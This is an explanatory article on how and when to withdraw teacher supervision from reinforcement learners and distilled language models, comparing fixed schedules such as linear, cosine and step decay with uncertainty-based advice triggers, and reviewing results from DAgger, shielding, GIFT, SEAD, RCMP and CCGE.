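# When to withdraw supervision from a reinforcement learner: fixed schedules and competence triggers

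## Teachers, students and what withdrawal means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for its results. Learning this way is slow, and a program built on neural networks may need millions of interactions with its task. Engineers therefore often supply help: an expert who suggests moves, an operator who takes the controls when something goes wrong, or a training objective that rewards imitating an older program. The learner is the *student*, and the source of help, whether a person or a program, is the *teacher*. At some point the student usually has to manage without the teacher. *Withdrawal* is any reduction in the teacher's influence, and *handover* is the point from which the student acts or learns alone. An engineer can time withdrawal with a *fixed schedule*, which is set in advance and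 depends only on how long training has run, or with a *competence trigger*, which depends on a measurement of the student.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to reach a door at one end of a row of five squares. There is a stairwell at the other end, and an attempt ends when the robot reaches either. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the square it occupies. Its *actions* are a step towards the door and a step towards the stairs. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Learning means changing the policy to increase total reward.

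The *value function* gives the total reward the robot can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy. Designers usually make later reward count for less by multiplying it by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 and a robot that always heads for the door, the square beside the door has a value of 1, the middle square 0.9 and the square beside the stairs 0.81. A *Q-function* gives the total reward the robot can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and then follows the policy. Stepping back from the middle square and then heading for the door is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Stepping forward is worth 0.9, so the backward step has an *advantage* of about −0.17. The layout follows an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field.

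The five-square example is easy, but in a real room, with furniture and thousands of possible positions, a robot that moves at random may take a very long time to touch the door. Every attempt scores zero until it does. Murphy lists this problem, called *sparse reward*, among the main difficulties of reinforcement learning, and it is a major reason to have a teacher.

### Three forms of supervision

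In *action advising*, the teacher tells the student which action to take in particular states. Either the teacher chooses when to give advice or the student asks for it. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) let the student ask, but limit how many times it can do so with an *advice budget*. Reducing supervision here means giving advice on fewer steps.

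An *override* replaces an action that the student has already chosen, as when a robot turns towards the stairs and the operator steers it back. Less supervision means intervening less often or against fewer kinds of danger. Overriding is similar to advising, because many students carry out whatever the teacher suggests. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes such compulsory advice as overriding the student's policy. The remaining differences are mostly who starts the exchange and whether the student had already chosen another action.

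The remaining form works inside the training objective. Training adjusts the student to make a number, the *loss*, as small as possible, and an engineer can add an imitation term to that number. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × (cross-entropy between teacher and student)

The cross-entropy is smallest when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher. If the teacher steps forward on the middle square with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 once the student matches the teacher. The weight λ sets how much the cross-entropy counts relative to reward, so less supervision means a smaller λ. Schmitt and colleagues wanted λ to reach zero at some point in training and stay there.

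Advice and overrides change what the robot does during training. An imitation term changes only what it learns from each crossing, so the robot acts for itself from the start and its success rate during training shows what it can do alone. With advice or overrides, the success rate depends on both the robot and the operator. A robot that reaches the door 95 times in 100 may owe most of those arrivals to the operator, so measuring its own ability means switching the teacher off for a while.

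### Four distinctions among withdrawal rules

Withdrawal rules differ along four lines, and the table gives a simple rule for the robot in each cell.

| Distinction | One kind of rule | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Time or measurement | The teacher leaves after 1,000 crossings. | The teacher leaves once the robot succeeds in 19 of 20 solo tests. |
| Whole task or state by state | The teacher stops advising everywhere in the room at once. | The teacher stops advising on open floor but continues near the stairs. |
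| Gradual or abrupt | The teacher advises on every step at first, then on 10% fewer after each 100 crossings. | The teacher advises on every step up to crossing 1,000 and on none afterwards. |
| Reversible or permanent | The teacher comes back if the robot falls twice in a row. | The engineer removes the teacher's controls for good. |

Any actual rule needs a choice on every row. Fading an imitation weight to zero by a set date is timed, gradual and permanent, and covers the whole task. In the main rule that Sahir and colleagues tested, the student requests advice wherever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. That rule uses a measurement, works state by state and switches abruptly. It is reversible while budget remains, since a student that has stopped asking will start again when it meets something unfamiliar. Once the budget runs out, the withdrawal is permanent, however uncertain the student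 is. Sahir and colleagues compared this rule with "early advising", which spends the same kind of budget at the start of training and then stops.

Rules that decide state by state whether to withdraw the teacher tend to be reversible, because the decision is made again as the student reaches new states. If a rule withdraws the teacher from the whole task at once, a premature withdrawal is permanent unless someone has planned for the teacher's return.

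### Why withdraw help at all

Teachers are expensive because a human adviser has limited hours and a large neural network uses computing power every time the student consults it. In a language-model experiment described in *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, the teacher accounted for slightly more than half of the computation in the final stage of training, although it only graded text that the student had written. More generally, Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that under a fixed computing budget, computation spent on a larger teacher could have been used to train the student more.

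An imperfect teacher can also limit how well the student eventually performs. Schmitt and colleagues trained a large network on 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, with a smaller network as teacher. On a scale where 100 is human performance, the teacher scored 39.7. A student with a constant imitation weight of 1 scored 40.0 after a billion frames, against 31.1 for an identical network with no teacher. After ten billion frames, the student had improved only to 41.2, while the network without a teacher had reached 51.9. The best of the students whose imitation weight faded to zero reached 60.8. Castagna describes a similar danger in action advising, where outdated advice may overwrite a better policy that the student has since learned.

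A student can outperform its teacher. In one test in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), a student learned grade-school mathematics by imitating a teacher of the same size and surpassed the teacher's accuracy of 20.5%. Song and Zheng review experiments in which improving the teacher helped a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made the student worse. Those experiments used fixed texts and no reward, so they apply only loosely to reinforcement learning.

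The student may also come to rely on help that will not be there later. A robot that has only ever followed the teacher's path has no practice at getting back onto it. One small error puts it on a part of the floor it has never seen, where it makes another error, and so on. Song and Zheng give the standard worst-case result for pure imitation of an expert. If the student errs at a rate ε in the expert's states, the total cost over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T², so doubling the length of the crossing makes the worst case four times as bad. Overrides can produce the same gap in experience if the operator always steps in before the robot gets into trouble. The teacher may also have information that the student lacks. If the teacher has a ceiling camera, it can see behind the sofa, and its advice to turn left will then depend on something the robot's own sensors cannot detect.

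These reasons favor withdrawing the teacher at different times. If the only concern is the resources supervision uses, the teacher should go when further help no longer justifies them, even if the student is still mediocre. The teacher's cap on the student's performance starts to matter at about the time the student catches up, which happens early when the teacher is weak. A student that will eventually work alone needs to practice alone before handover, including recovering from its own mistakes.

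### Competence, confidence and calibration

*Competence* is how well the student would do without the teacher. Nobody can observe it directly while the teacher is helping, so a trigger relies on a *competence estimate*, which can be a success rate in tests, a count of recent interventions, or the student's confidence (the probability of success it reports).

If the robot reports a 90% chance of success before each of 100 solo crossings but succeeds in 60, its confidence is 90%, its competence is 60%, and the gap of 30 percentage points is its *overconfidence*. An engineer who had planned to withdraw the teacher once reported confidence reached 85% would do so, expecting about 10 failures per 100 crossings but getting 40.

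*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a student is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the attempts it rates at 90% succeed. A well-calibrated student can still perform poorly. A robot that reports 60% confidence when descending stairs and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but falls often. The engineer can tell from its reported confidence that it still needs the teacher.

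Calibration on average is not enough for a rule that decides state by state whether to withdraw supervision. Suppose a robot crosses a room 100 times. It succeeds on 45 of the 50 crossings that start on the clear side and 15 of the 50 that start on the cluttered side. If it reports a 60% chance of success every time, it is calibrated on average, but its reports are useless for deciding where the teacher should stay because they are the same on both sides.

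### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many triggers estimate competence from the learner's uncertainty, which can be aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. For example, a robot may slide sideways half the time on a wet patch of floor, whatever it has learned. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of experience, as in a corner the robot has never visited, and more data would remove it. A teacher who waits for all uncertainty to disappear would never stop supervising the robot on the wet patch, so a withdrawal rule needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

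*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One is to train several networks independently, each of which predicts a result and a spread around it. The average spread estimates the aleatoric part, and disagreement between the predictions estimates the epistemic part. If three networks all predict a return of 0.5 with a wide spread, the floor is probably just slippery. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, they probably have too little training data from this corner.

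Charpentier and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to fall as an agent trains for longer in the same environment. Dropout, a popular method that needs less computation, switches off random parts of a single network and records how much its answers vary. It fails the requirement because this variation provably does not settle down as data accumulate. Some standard policy networks have the opposite fault of giving overconfident outputs for extreme inputs, where a teacher might be needed. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure competence, because a robot that has taken the same clumsy route a thousand times can predict the result very precisely.

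### Two training methods for language models

Some of the later experiments train large language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that first appeared in the DeepSeekMath work, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Many older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate values, but GRPO does not use one. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and a program scores each one. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets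 about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A weak student facing hard problems can keep getting every answer wrong for a long time, and help from a teacher is one way to change that.

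On-policy distillation trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities on text that the student itself wrote. Thinking Machines compare it to having a chess coach grade each of a beginner's own moves. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won, and copying a teacher's texts is like watching a grandmaster reach positions that the beginner never will. In the most common version of on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher scores only the token that the student picked. If the student gave that token a probability of 50%, the update makes it less likely when the teacher gives it 10% and more likely when the teacher gives it 90%. An earlier method, kickstarting, trained the student on its own experience both to imitate a teacher and to earn reward.

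A student learns quickly when the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines cite results for the Qwen3 models in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time to reach 67.6% on a mathematics benchmark, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point took 1,800 hours to reach 74.4%. But Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's mistaken text. An engineer can withdraw supervision by having the teacher grade fewer tokens, or by lowering the weight on its grades and letting a reward-based method such as GRPO take over.

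## Withdrawal on a fixed schedule

A fixed schedule can be written as a function w(t) that gives the amount of supervision at each training step t, such as the weight on an imitation loss, the probability that an override is active, or the share of the student's tokens that the teacher grades. The function may contain constants, such as the starting amount and the step at which supervision ends, but it uses no measurement of the student, so strong and weak students on the same schedule get the same w(t).

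### Linear, cosine and step schedules

Most schedules have a starting amount w₀ and a *horizon* N, the step at which supervision reaches its final level. Three shapes are common. Before step N they follow these formulas, and from step N onwards w(t) is zero:

linear: w(t) = w₀ × (1 − t/N)

cosine: w(t) = w₀ × ½ × (1 + cos(πt/N))

step: w(t) = w₀

A linear schedule reduces supervision by the same amount at every step. A cosine schedule reduces it slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. A step schedule keeps supervision at full strength, then removes it all at once.

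Some fixed schedules lower the teacher's weight without taking it to zero. In *ATOD*, Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on multi-turn tasks and lowered the teacher's weight linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over 80 steps. They kept it at 0.1 until training ended at step 150, to stop the student drifting too far. Over the same 80 steps they raised the weight on reward from 1.0 to 2.0, so the teacher's weight started equal to the reward's and ended at a twentieth of it.

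The table gives w(t) for N = 80 and w₀ = 1, with approximate totals for a training run of 150 steps.

| Schedule | t = 0 | t = 20 | t = 40 | t = 60 | t = 80 | t = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Linear to a floor of 0.1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 51 |

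A step schedule supplies twice as much help as a linear one with the same horizon, so comparing them at N = 80 changes the total amount of help as well as the shape of the schedule. An *equal-budget comparison* gives both schedules the same total amount of teacher help, which here would require moving the step to t = 40. Most of the experiments below do not match the totals. Early advising is a step schedule whose horizon is the moment the advice budget runs out.

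### DAgger's decaying mixture

Withdrawing a teacher on a fixed schedule goes back at least to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). DAgger uses pure imitation, with no reward, and works in rounds. At each step of a round, the expert acts with probability β and the learner acts otherwise. The expert then labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there. The engineer adds these labels to the earlier ones and retrains the learner on all of them. β is 1 in the first round and shrinks from then on, for example by half each round.

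DAgger was designed to avoid the worst case for pure imitation, in which doubling the length of the task quadruples the learner's shortfall relative to the expert. Ross and colleagues proved that with DAgger this shortfall grows only in proportion to the length, provided that the expert can recover from a single mistake while losing little performance and that some available policy imitates the expert well.

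The proof requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero. If β halves each round, its average is 0.02 after 100 rounds and keeps falling. A constant β of 0.1 doesn't meet the requirement, because its average stays at 0.1. The requirement matters because the learner has to train on the states it reaches by itself. On a crossing of 100 steps, an expert that acts a tenth of the time will almost certainly take over at least once, and may steer the robot away from those states.

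The proof allows the decay to be abrupt, and the decay need not depend on how well the learner is doing. A version in which the expert has control only in the first round still meets the condition, and Ross and colleagues reported that it often performed best in practice. But DAgger's expert must keep labelling in every round, even after it gives up control, so the guarantee does not cover a learner that no longer has an expert and is learning from reward.

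### Fading out an override

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the teacher was a *shield*, a program that uses a partial model of the task to identify actions that could lead to disaster and prevent the student from choosing them. The students trained for 5,000 episodes (attempts) on each of six grid tasks, such as reaching a far corner while avoiding patrolling robots that they could see only at close range. The shield was always active for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or lowered the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table shows the students' average number of safety violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

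| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden removal after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |

A working shield allows no violations, so all 1,867 in the second row must have come after the shield was removed, and nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes ended in one. When they lost the shield, these students had never taken a forbidden action, so they had never been penalized for one. During a gradual removal, the shield still blocks most forbidden actions but occasionally lets one through, and the student can learn from the penalty while committing few violations.

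The comparison unfairly favors gradual removal. The fade began when the sudden version removed the shield, so the students in the gradual version had more protection in total. Some of the difference between 1,867 and 27 arose because their shield was still there. The difference after learning is harder to explain that way, but a comparison with equal total protection would have needed a later sudden removal.

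Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, saw a similar drop in a student trained to defend a simulated computer network. The teacher was a program already trained on the task for 100 episodes. In one version, it masked the student's choices, at first ruling out every action it did not recommend. Performance was high while the mask was on and fell noticeably when the student had to choose for itself. Lifting the mask in stages gave the best balance of early performance and smooth transition, with reward starting at about 50 and dropping to about 40 at its lowest.

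### Fading out an imitation loss

The same study also tested an imitation loss, for which the shape of the schedule made little difference. Tholl and colleagues reduced the teacher's share of the loss by 25% per training interval in one version and removed it completely after three intervals in the other. Averaged over ten runs, both kinds of student matched the teacher by about episode 20, while a student with no teacher needed about 110 episodes. The student with no teacher had caught up with the taught students by about episode 180, and the teacher had taken 100 episodes to train.

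The contrast probably arises because a student under a mask or a shield has to make unfamiliar choices once the restriction is removed, while a student with an imitation loss has chosen its own actions all along.

In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule more systematically. Their method combines GRPO with an imitation loss. The student writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and at each position the loss pushes it towards the token the teacher would have written next. The weight on that loss falls linearly. They compared four schedules over 300 steps. Each total in the table is the sum of the weights over all the steps.

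| Starting weight | Weight reaches zero | Total | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Never | 0.6 | Competitive at first, then an early plateau |
| 0.02 | Step 200 | 2.0 | Low early in training |
| 0.002 | Step 300 | 0.3 | Below the best schedule |
| 0.002 | Step 200 | 0.2 | Highest at the end |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the student needs a period of pure reinforcement learning before training ends. That is plausible, but the best schedule also gave the least guidance in total, so the smaller amount, rather than its timing, might explain the improvement. They did not try ending guidance before step 200, so an earlier end might work better still. Their results do show that the student does worse if the teacher is never withdrawn. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, a student with no teacher averaged 43.4, one with a constant imitation weight averaged 44.1, and one whose guidance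 ended at step 200 averaged 45.6, so about two-thirds of the 2.2-point gain from having a teacher depended on removing it.

Tan and colleagues report a larger effect from their own schedule. Across three sizes of student on household and shopping tasks, the average success rate was 83.9% with the schedule and 74.1% with constant weights. Much of that gap comes from the smallest student on the shopping task, which succeeded 86.7% of the time with the schedule and 49.2% with constant weights. In the other five combinations of student and task, success was about 4 points lower on average with constant weights. A hard switch from imitation alone to reward alone after 80 steps also did worse than the gradual schedule. However, that test changed more than the abruptness of the transition, because it also withheld reward for the first 80 steps.

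### Fewer tokens instead of a smaller weight

Lowering the weight on an imitation loss weakens good and bad advice alike. The alternative in *GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is to keep the weight at full strength and reduce the number of tokens to which it applies. The teacher is the same model as the student, except that it can see a worked solution. For the first 10 of 96 training steps it supervises every token. After that the share is

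share of tokens = (78 − t) / 68

until it reaches zero at step 78, and GRPO continues alone. At step 44 the teacher supervises half the tokens. To decide which half, Li and colleagues compare two changes to the model at each token, the one that would imitate the teacher and the one that would increase reward. They drop the tokens where the two conflict first, and keep longest those where the teacher's change adds something that the reward does not supply.

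On three sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.96%. A hard switch, from training with the teacher alone to GRPO, gave 77.37%. Fading the weight gave 76.09%, slightly below the model's 76.67% before any of this training. The hard switch thus did better than fading the weight, which conflicts with Tan and colleagues' finding that a hard switch is worse than a gradual change of weights. When Li and colleagues chose the tokens at random within the same budget, the average was 77.20%, about the same as for the hard switch. So the benefit seems to come mainly from choosing the right tokens, and little of it from fading the share.

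These differences are also small. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each. GIFT's largest lead over the hard switch, 3.3 points on one of those two, amounts to one problem. Li and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not equalize how much teaching each student received.

### A hard case: SEAD

Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, describe their method of on-policy distillation as competence-aware, which sounds like a competence trigger. One of its parts is an imitation weight that is supposed to fall as the student becomes more competent. The formula, with T for the total number of training steps, is

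α(t) = 0.4 × (1 + cos(πt/T))

This is a cosine schedule that starts at 0.8, passes 0.4 halfway through training and ends at 0, regardless of the student's competence. SEAD also has a "competence function", which sets how hard the practice problems may be, but it too depends only on time. Lee and colleagues measure each problem's difficulty by how often the student solves it, but only once, before training starts.

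SEAD also measures the current uncertainty of the student and the teacher at each token, and skips the token if both are confident. The cut-offs for confidence are percentiles, so it skips about half the tokens whether the student is weak or strong. Where the teacher is confident and the student is not, the student imitates the teacher at a constant weight. The falling weight applies only where the teacher is uncertain, so supervision is never completely withdrawn.

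By the definition at the start of this section, SEAD's falling weight and its sequence of problems are fixed schedules, but its choice of tokens is not. GIFT also mixes the two approaches, because the point in training determines how many tokens the teacher supervises and a measurement determines which ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SEAD's falling weight makes sense only if competence keeps rising, and they rely on the easy-to-hard sequence of problems to ensure that it does. But that sequence is also fixed in advance, so if the student got worse halfway through, the weight would keep falling and the problems would keep getting harder.

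The schedule had little effect by itself. It raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.18 to 59.40, while ordering the problems from easy to hard raised it to 63.38. Adding the schedule to the choice of tokens raised the score by 4.2 points, but by only 0.6 when the problems were also ordered.

### The case for schedules and the problem of the horizon

With a fixed schedule, an engineer knows before training starts how much help the student will receive. Li and colleagues could calculate that their teacher would supervise at most 45% of tokens over the whole run, and that they could stop running the teacher at step 78. Another laboratory can reproduce the schedule from a couple of numbers. Engineers also don't have to interrupt training to test the student alone or train several networks to estimate uncertainty. This simplicity makes schedules a natural baseline for more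 elaborate rules, including GATS and RetireOPD, which withdraw the teacher when measured performance reaches a threshold.

A fixed schedule also doesn't depend on the student's estimate of its own competence, so a robot that overestimates its competence still keeps its teacher until step N. However, the engineer has to predict when the student will be ready in order to choose N, and that prediction can be wrong.

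The date of withdrawal varies widely. Tholl and colleagues ended the abrupt version of their imitation loss after about 5% of training, and Carr and colleagues began to withdraw the shield after 20%. The teacher's weight reached its final level after 53% of training in ATOD and 67% in Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization, and GIFT removed its teacher after 81%. No theory in these studies predicts the right date for a new task, so engineers find it by trial and error. Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of dates and schedule shapes in a preliminary search. Each trial is another training run with a teacher, so the search can use more supervision than a good schedule saves. If the teacher is a person, seven training runs may be impractical.

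No single horizon suits students who learn at different speeds, however careful the search for one. Suppose two robots train with the same teacher, which crosses a room successfully 70% of the time. One robot works in an open room and overtakes the teacher at step 35. The other works in a cluttered room and, with the teacher's help, would reach a solo success rate of 20% at step 120. Assume this rate is enough for it to keep learning from reward alone. An engineer averages the two steps, gets about 78, and chooses a step schedule with N = 80.

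The robot in the open room then spends 45 steps imitating a teacher that is worse than itself. The robot in the cluttered room loses its teacher 40 steps too early, when it succeeds on, say, 2% of its solo attempts. If it learns by GRPO from groups of eight attempts, all eight will fail in about 85% of groups, and it will learn nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 20%, all eight would fail in only 17% of groups. Moving the horizon to 120 would fix the problem for this robot, but the other would then imitate a worse teacher for 85 steps. A linear schedule would reduce both errors but not remove them, because it still assigns the two robots the same weight at each step.

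## Asking for advice when uncertain

With an *uncertainty trigger*, the student measures its uncertainty in each state and asks the teacher for an action only if that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. As the student learns, its uncertainty should exceed the threshold in fewer states, so it should ask less often without needing a horizon. In the example of the two robots, the one in the open room would soon stop asking, while the one in the cluttered room would keep asking for longer.

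### Three premises and how each can fail

The case for this rule rests on three premises:

1. The student measures its epistemic uncertainty accurately.
2. Epistemic uncertainty falls as the student becomes more competent.
3. A student with little uncertainty in a state does not need help there.

Suppose the robot has never reached the door and measures its uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks. The networks have been trained only on rewards of zero, so they may all predict a value near zero for every square. They then agree almost perfectly, and the robot does not ask for advice even though it has not learned how to reach the door.

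Uncertainty can also rise with competence. A robot that has just learned to get past the sofa now reaches a part of the floor it has never seen. In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) observed this rise in a student learning to balance a pole. Its uncertainty went up before it came down, while its scores mostly improved. A trigger applied state by state can handle this, because the robot asks for advice only in the new part of the room.

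The third premise fails when the robot has settled on a route that is longer than necessary. If it always reaches the door in six steps, its networks will all predict a value of about 0.59, so it will not ask for advice, even though a teacher could have shown it a three-step route worth 0.81.

### RCMP: disagreement between value heads

Several later studies build on Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), a method from Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They state the first premise openly: low uncertainty means that a value estimate has nearly settled, "assuming that the uncertainty estimation is accurate". RCMP works as follows:

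1. The student's network has several output layers, called *heads*, on top of shared layers. Each head predicts the Q-value of every action. The heads start from different random weights and can train on different samples of experience, so they should agree only where experience has brought them together.
2. In each state, the student calculates the variance of the heads' predictions for each action, then averages these variances over the actions.
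3. If the average exceeds the threshold and the teacher is available, the student asks for an action and carries it out. Otherwise it acts as usual.
4. The student learns from the result in the same way in both cases. Because it has no imitation loss, it can go on to outperform the teacher.

The table applies this to the robot on the middle square, with five heads and the threshold of 0.11 that Da Silva and colleagues used in their simpler task.

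| Stage | Step | Predictions of the five heads | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Towards the door | 0.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.152 |
| Early | Towards the stairs | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Late | Towards the door | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Late | Towards the stairs | 0.60, 0.80, 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.006 |

The average variance is 0.126 early in training, so the robot asks for advice, but it later falls to about 0.003 and the robot acts alone. These values depend on the scale of the reward. If the door were worth 10 instead of 1, every variance would be 100 times as large, and the late average would be about 0.3, which would still trigger a request. An engineer therefore has to choose a new threshold for each task.

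Da Silva and colleagues tested RCMP in a gridworld, where the student had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and in the Atari game Pong. They compared it with no advice, advice at random times, and importance advising, in which the teacher advises when its own Q-function gives the best and worst actions very different values. In the gridworld, the teacher was optimal and could advise on at most 700 steps. RCMP tied with importance advising over 200 repetitions and used less advice. The RCMP student stopped asking before reaching the limit, while the other two advised students reached it. In Pong, the teacher was a previously trained program. RCMP scored higher than all three alternatives over 20 repetitions, again with less advice, although the error bands plotted for Pong are only 60% confidence intervals.

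In both tasks, requests faded on their own. But the baselines did not include early advising, in which the student asks on every step until its budget runs out. In Pong, the students with random and importance advising spent their budgets quickly, but they did not take advice on every step. RCMP also made its requests early, so early advising with the same amount of advice might have done as well.

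### RCMP with other measures of uncertainty

*Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) tests RCMP with three measures of uncertainty. In one task, CartPole, the student pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and can score up to 200. Each student could ask a teacher with a perfect score for advice up to 2,000 times. The table gives averages over 15 runs.

| Measure of uncertainty | Requests by episode 30 | Requests by episode 100 | Score at episode 30 | Score at episode 50 |
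|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | 1 | 1,653 | 51 | 188 |
| Dropout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 184 |
| Predicted spread of returns | 262 | 409 | 165 | 200 |
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 49 | 172 |

The student that asked for advice when its networks disagreed rarely asked during its first 30 episodes, when it was at its worst. Untrained networks tend to predict values near zero, so its networks probably agreed for the same reason as those of the robot that had never found the door. Almost half of this student's requests came after episode 50, when it was already scoring 188. With dropout, measured uncertainty kept rising even after the student had solved the task. So on CartPole, neither measure of epistemic uncertainty behaved as the argument for the trigger requires.

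The best student used the predicted spread of returns to decide when to ask for advice. That spread is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, so in theory it should be a poor guide to when advice would help. The same student also did best on a second task, but on the two hardest tasks it did about as well as the student that used disagreement between networks.

Nuttall also had to set the threshold separately for each task, at 0.05 for one and 16 for another. To avoid this, he proposed comparing the student's current uncertainty with recent values. The student asks for advice when its uncertainty is higher than a certain share of those values, and that share goes up after an episode with an above-average reward and down after a poor one. This cut the dropout student's requests on CartPole by a third. Scores were about the same overall as with fixed thresholds. The rule is partly a performance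 trigger, because reward affects when the student asks.

### Early advice and reused advice

Sahir and colleagues included early advising among their baselines. The table shows average scores over all of training in five Atari games, with ten runs per entry. The method in the last column also reuses old advice.

| Game | No advice | Early advice | Advice when uncertain | Advice when uncertain, with reuse |
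|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,047 |

Asking for advice when uncertain was no better than asking at the start. The differences between the two could be due to chance in all five games, and in Q*bert the student with no teacher beat both.

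Sahir and colleagues tested a version of the trigger that could be improved. They estimated uncertainty with dropout and set the threshold at the 70th percentile of the student's recent uncertainty. With a percentile, the engineer doesn't have to choose a threshold for each game, but the threshold falls as the student becomes more certain. Once uncertainty levels off, about 30% of states will exceed it, however competent the student is. The student therefore keeps asking for advice until the budget runs out, and the budget, more than the trigger, determines when supervision ends.

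The reuse method comes from *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021). The student trains a separate network to predict the teacher's advice and asks the teacher only where this network is uncertain, which usually means the student has had no advice in similar states. Where the network is confident, the student can follow its prediction without using any of the advice budget. In Sahir and colleagues' version, the student's own uncertainty determines when it asks for advice, and the imitation network's uncertainty determines when it reuses advice.

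They expected this dual rule to do better than the original, but found no statistically significant difference. Reusing advice made a large difference in some games. It raised the average score in Pong from −4.1 to 2.1 and the final score in Q*bert from 2,307 to 3,654, against 2,679 with no advice. The probability that the student reused advice in a given episode fell from 0.5 to 0.1 on a fixed schedule but never reached zero, so the teacher continued to influence the student after it stopped giving advice.

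### Critic Confidence Guided Exploration

In RCMP, the student asks because it is uncertain about the state as a whole. Tai and colleagues instead compare two actions, the student's and the teacher's, in a method called Critic Confidence Guided Exploration (CCGE). It uses an *actor-critic* learner, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their Q-values. CCGE gives each action an optimistic value:

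upper bound = estimated Q-value + epistemic uncertainty

It then calculates the *normalized gain*, k:

k = (upper bound of teacher's action − upper bound of student's action) / estimated Q-value of student's action

If k is at least λ, a set threshold, the student carries out the teacher's action and trains the actor to imitate it. Otherwise the student chooses its own action and trains the actor to increase the critic's estimate. Tai and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked well for most tasks, but that values near 0.1 could be better where rewards were hard to find.

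Suppose the critic gives the robot's own action a value of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the teacher's action a value of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.8. The upper bounds are 0.6 and 1.2, so k = (1.2 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.2, and the robot follows the teacher. After the robot has tried the teacher's action several times, its uncertainty might fall to 0.2. If the estimated value is still 0.4, both upper bounds are 0.6, k is zero, and the robot goes back to its own action because the teacher's has turned out to be no better.

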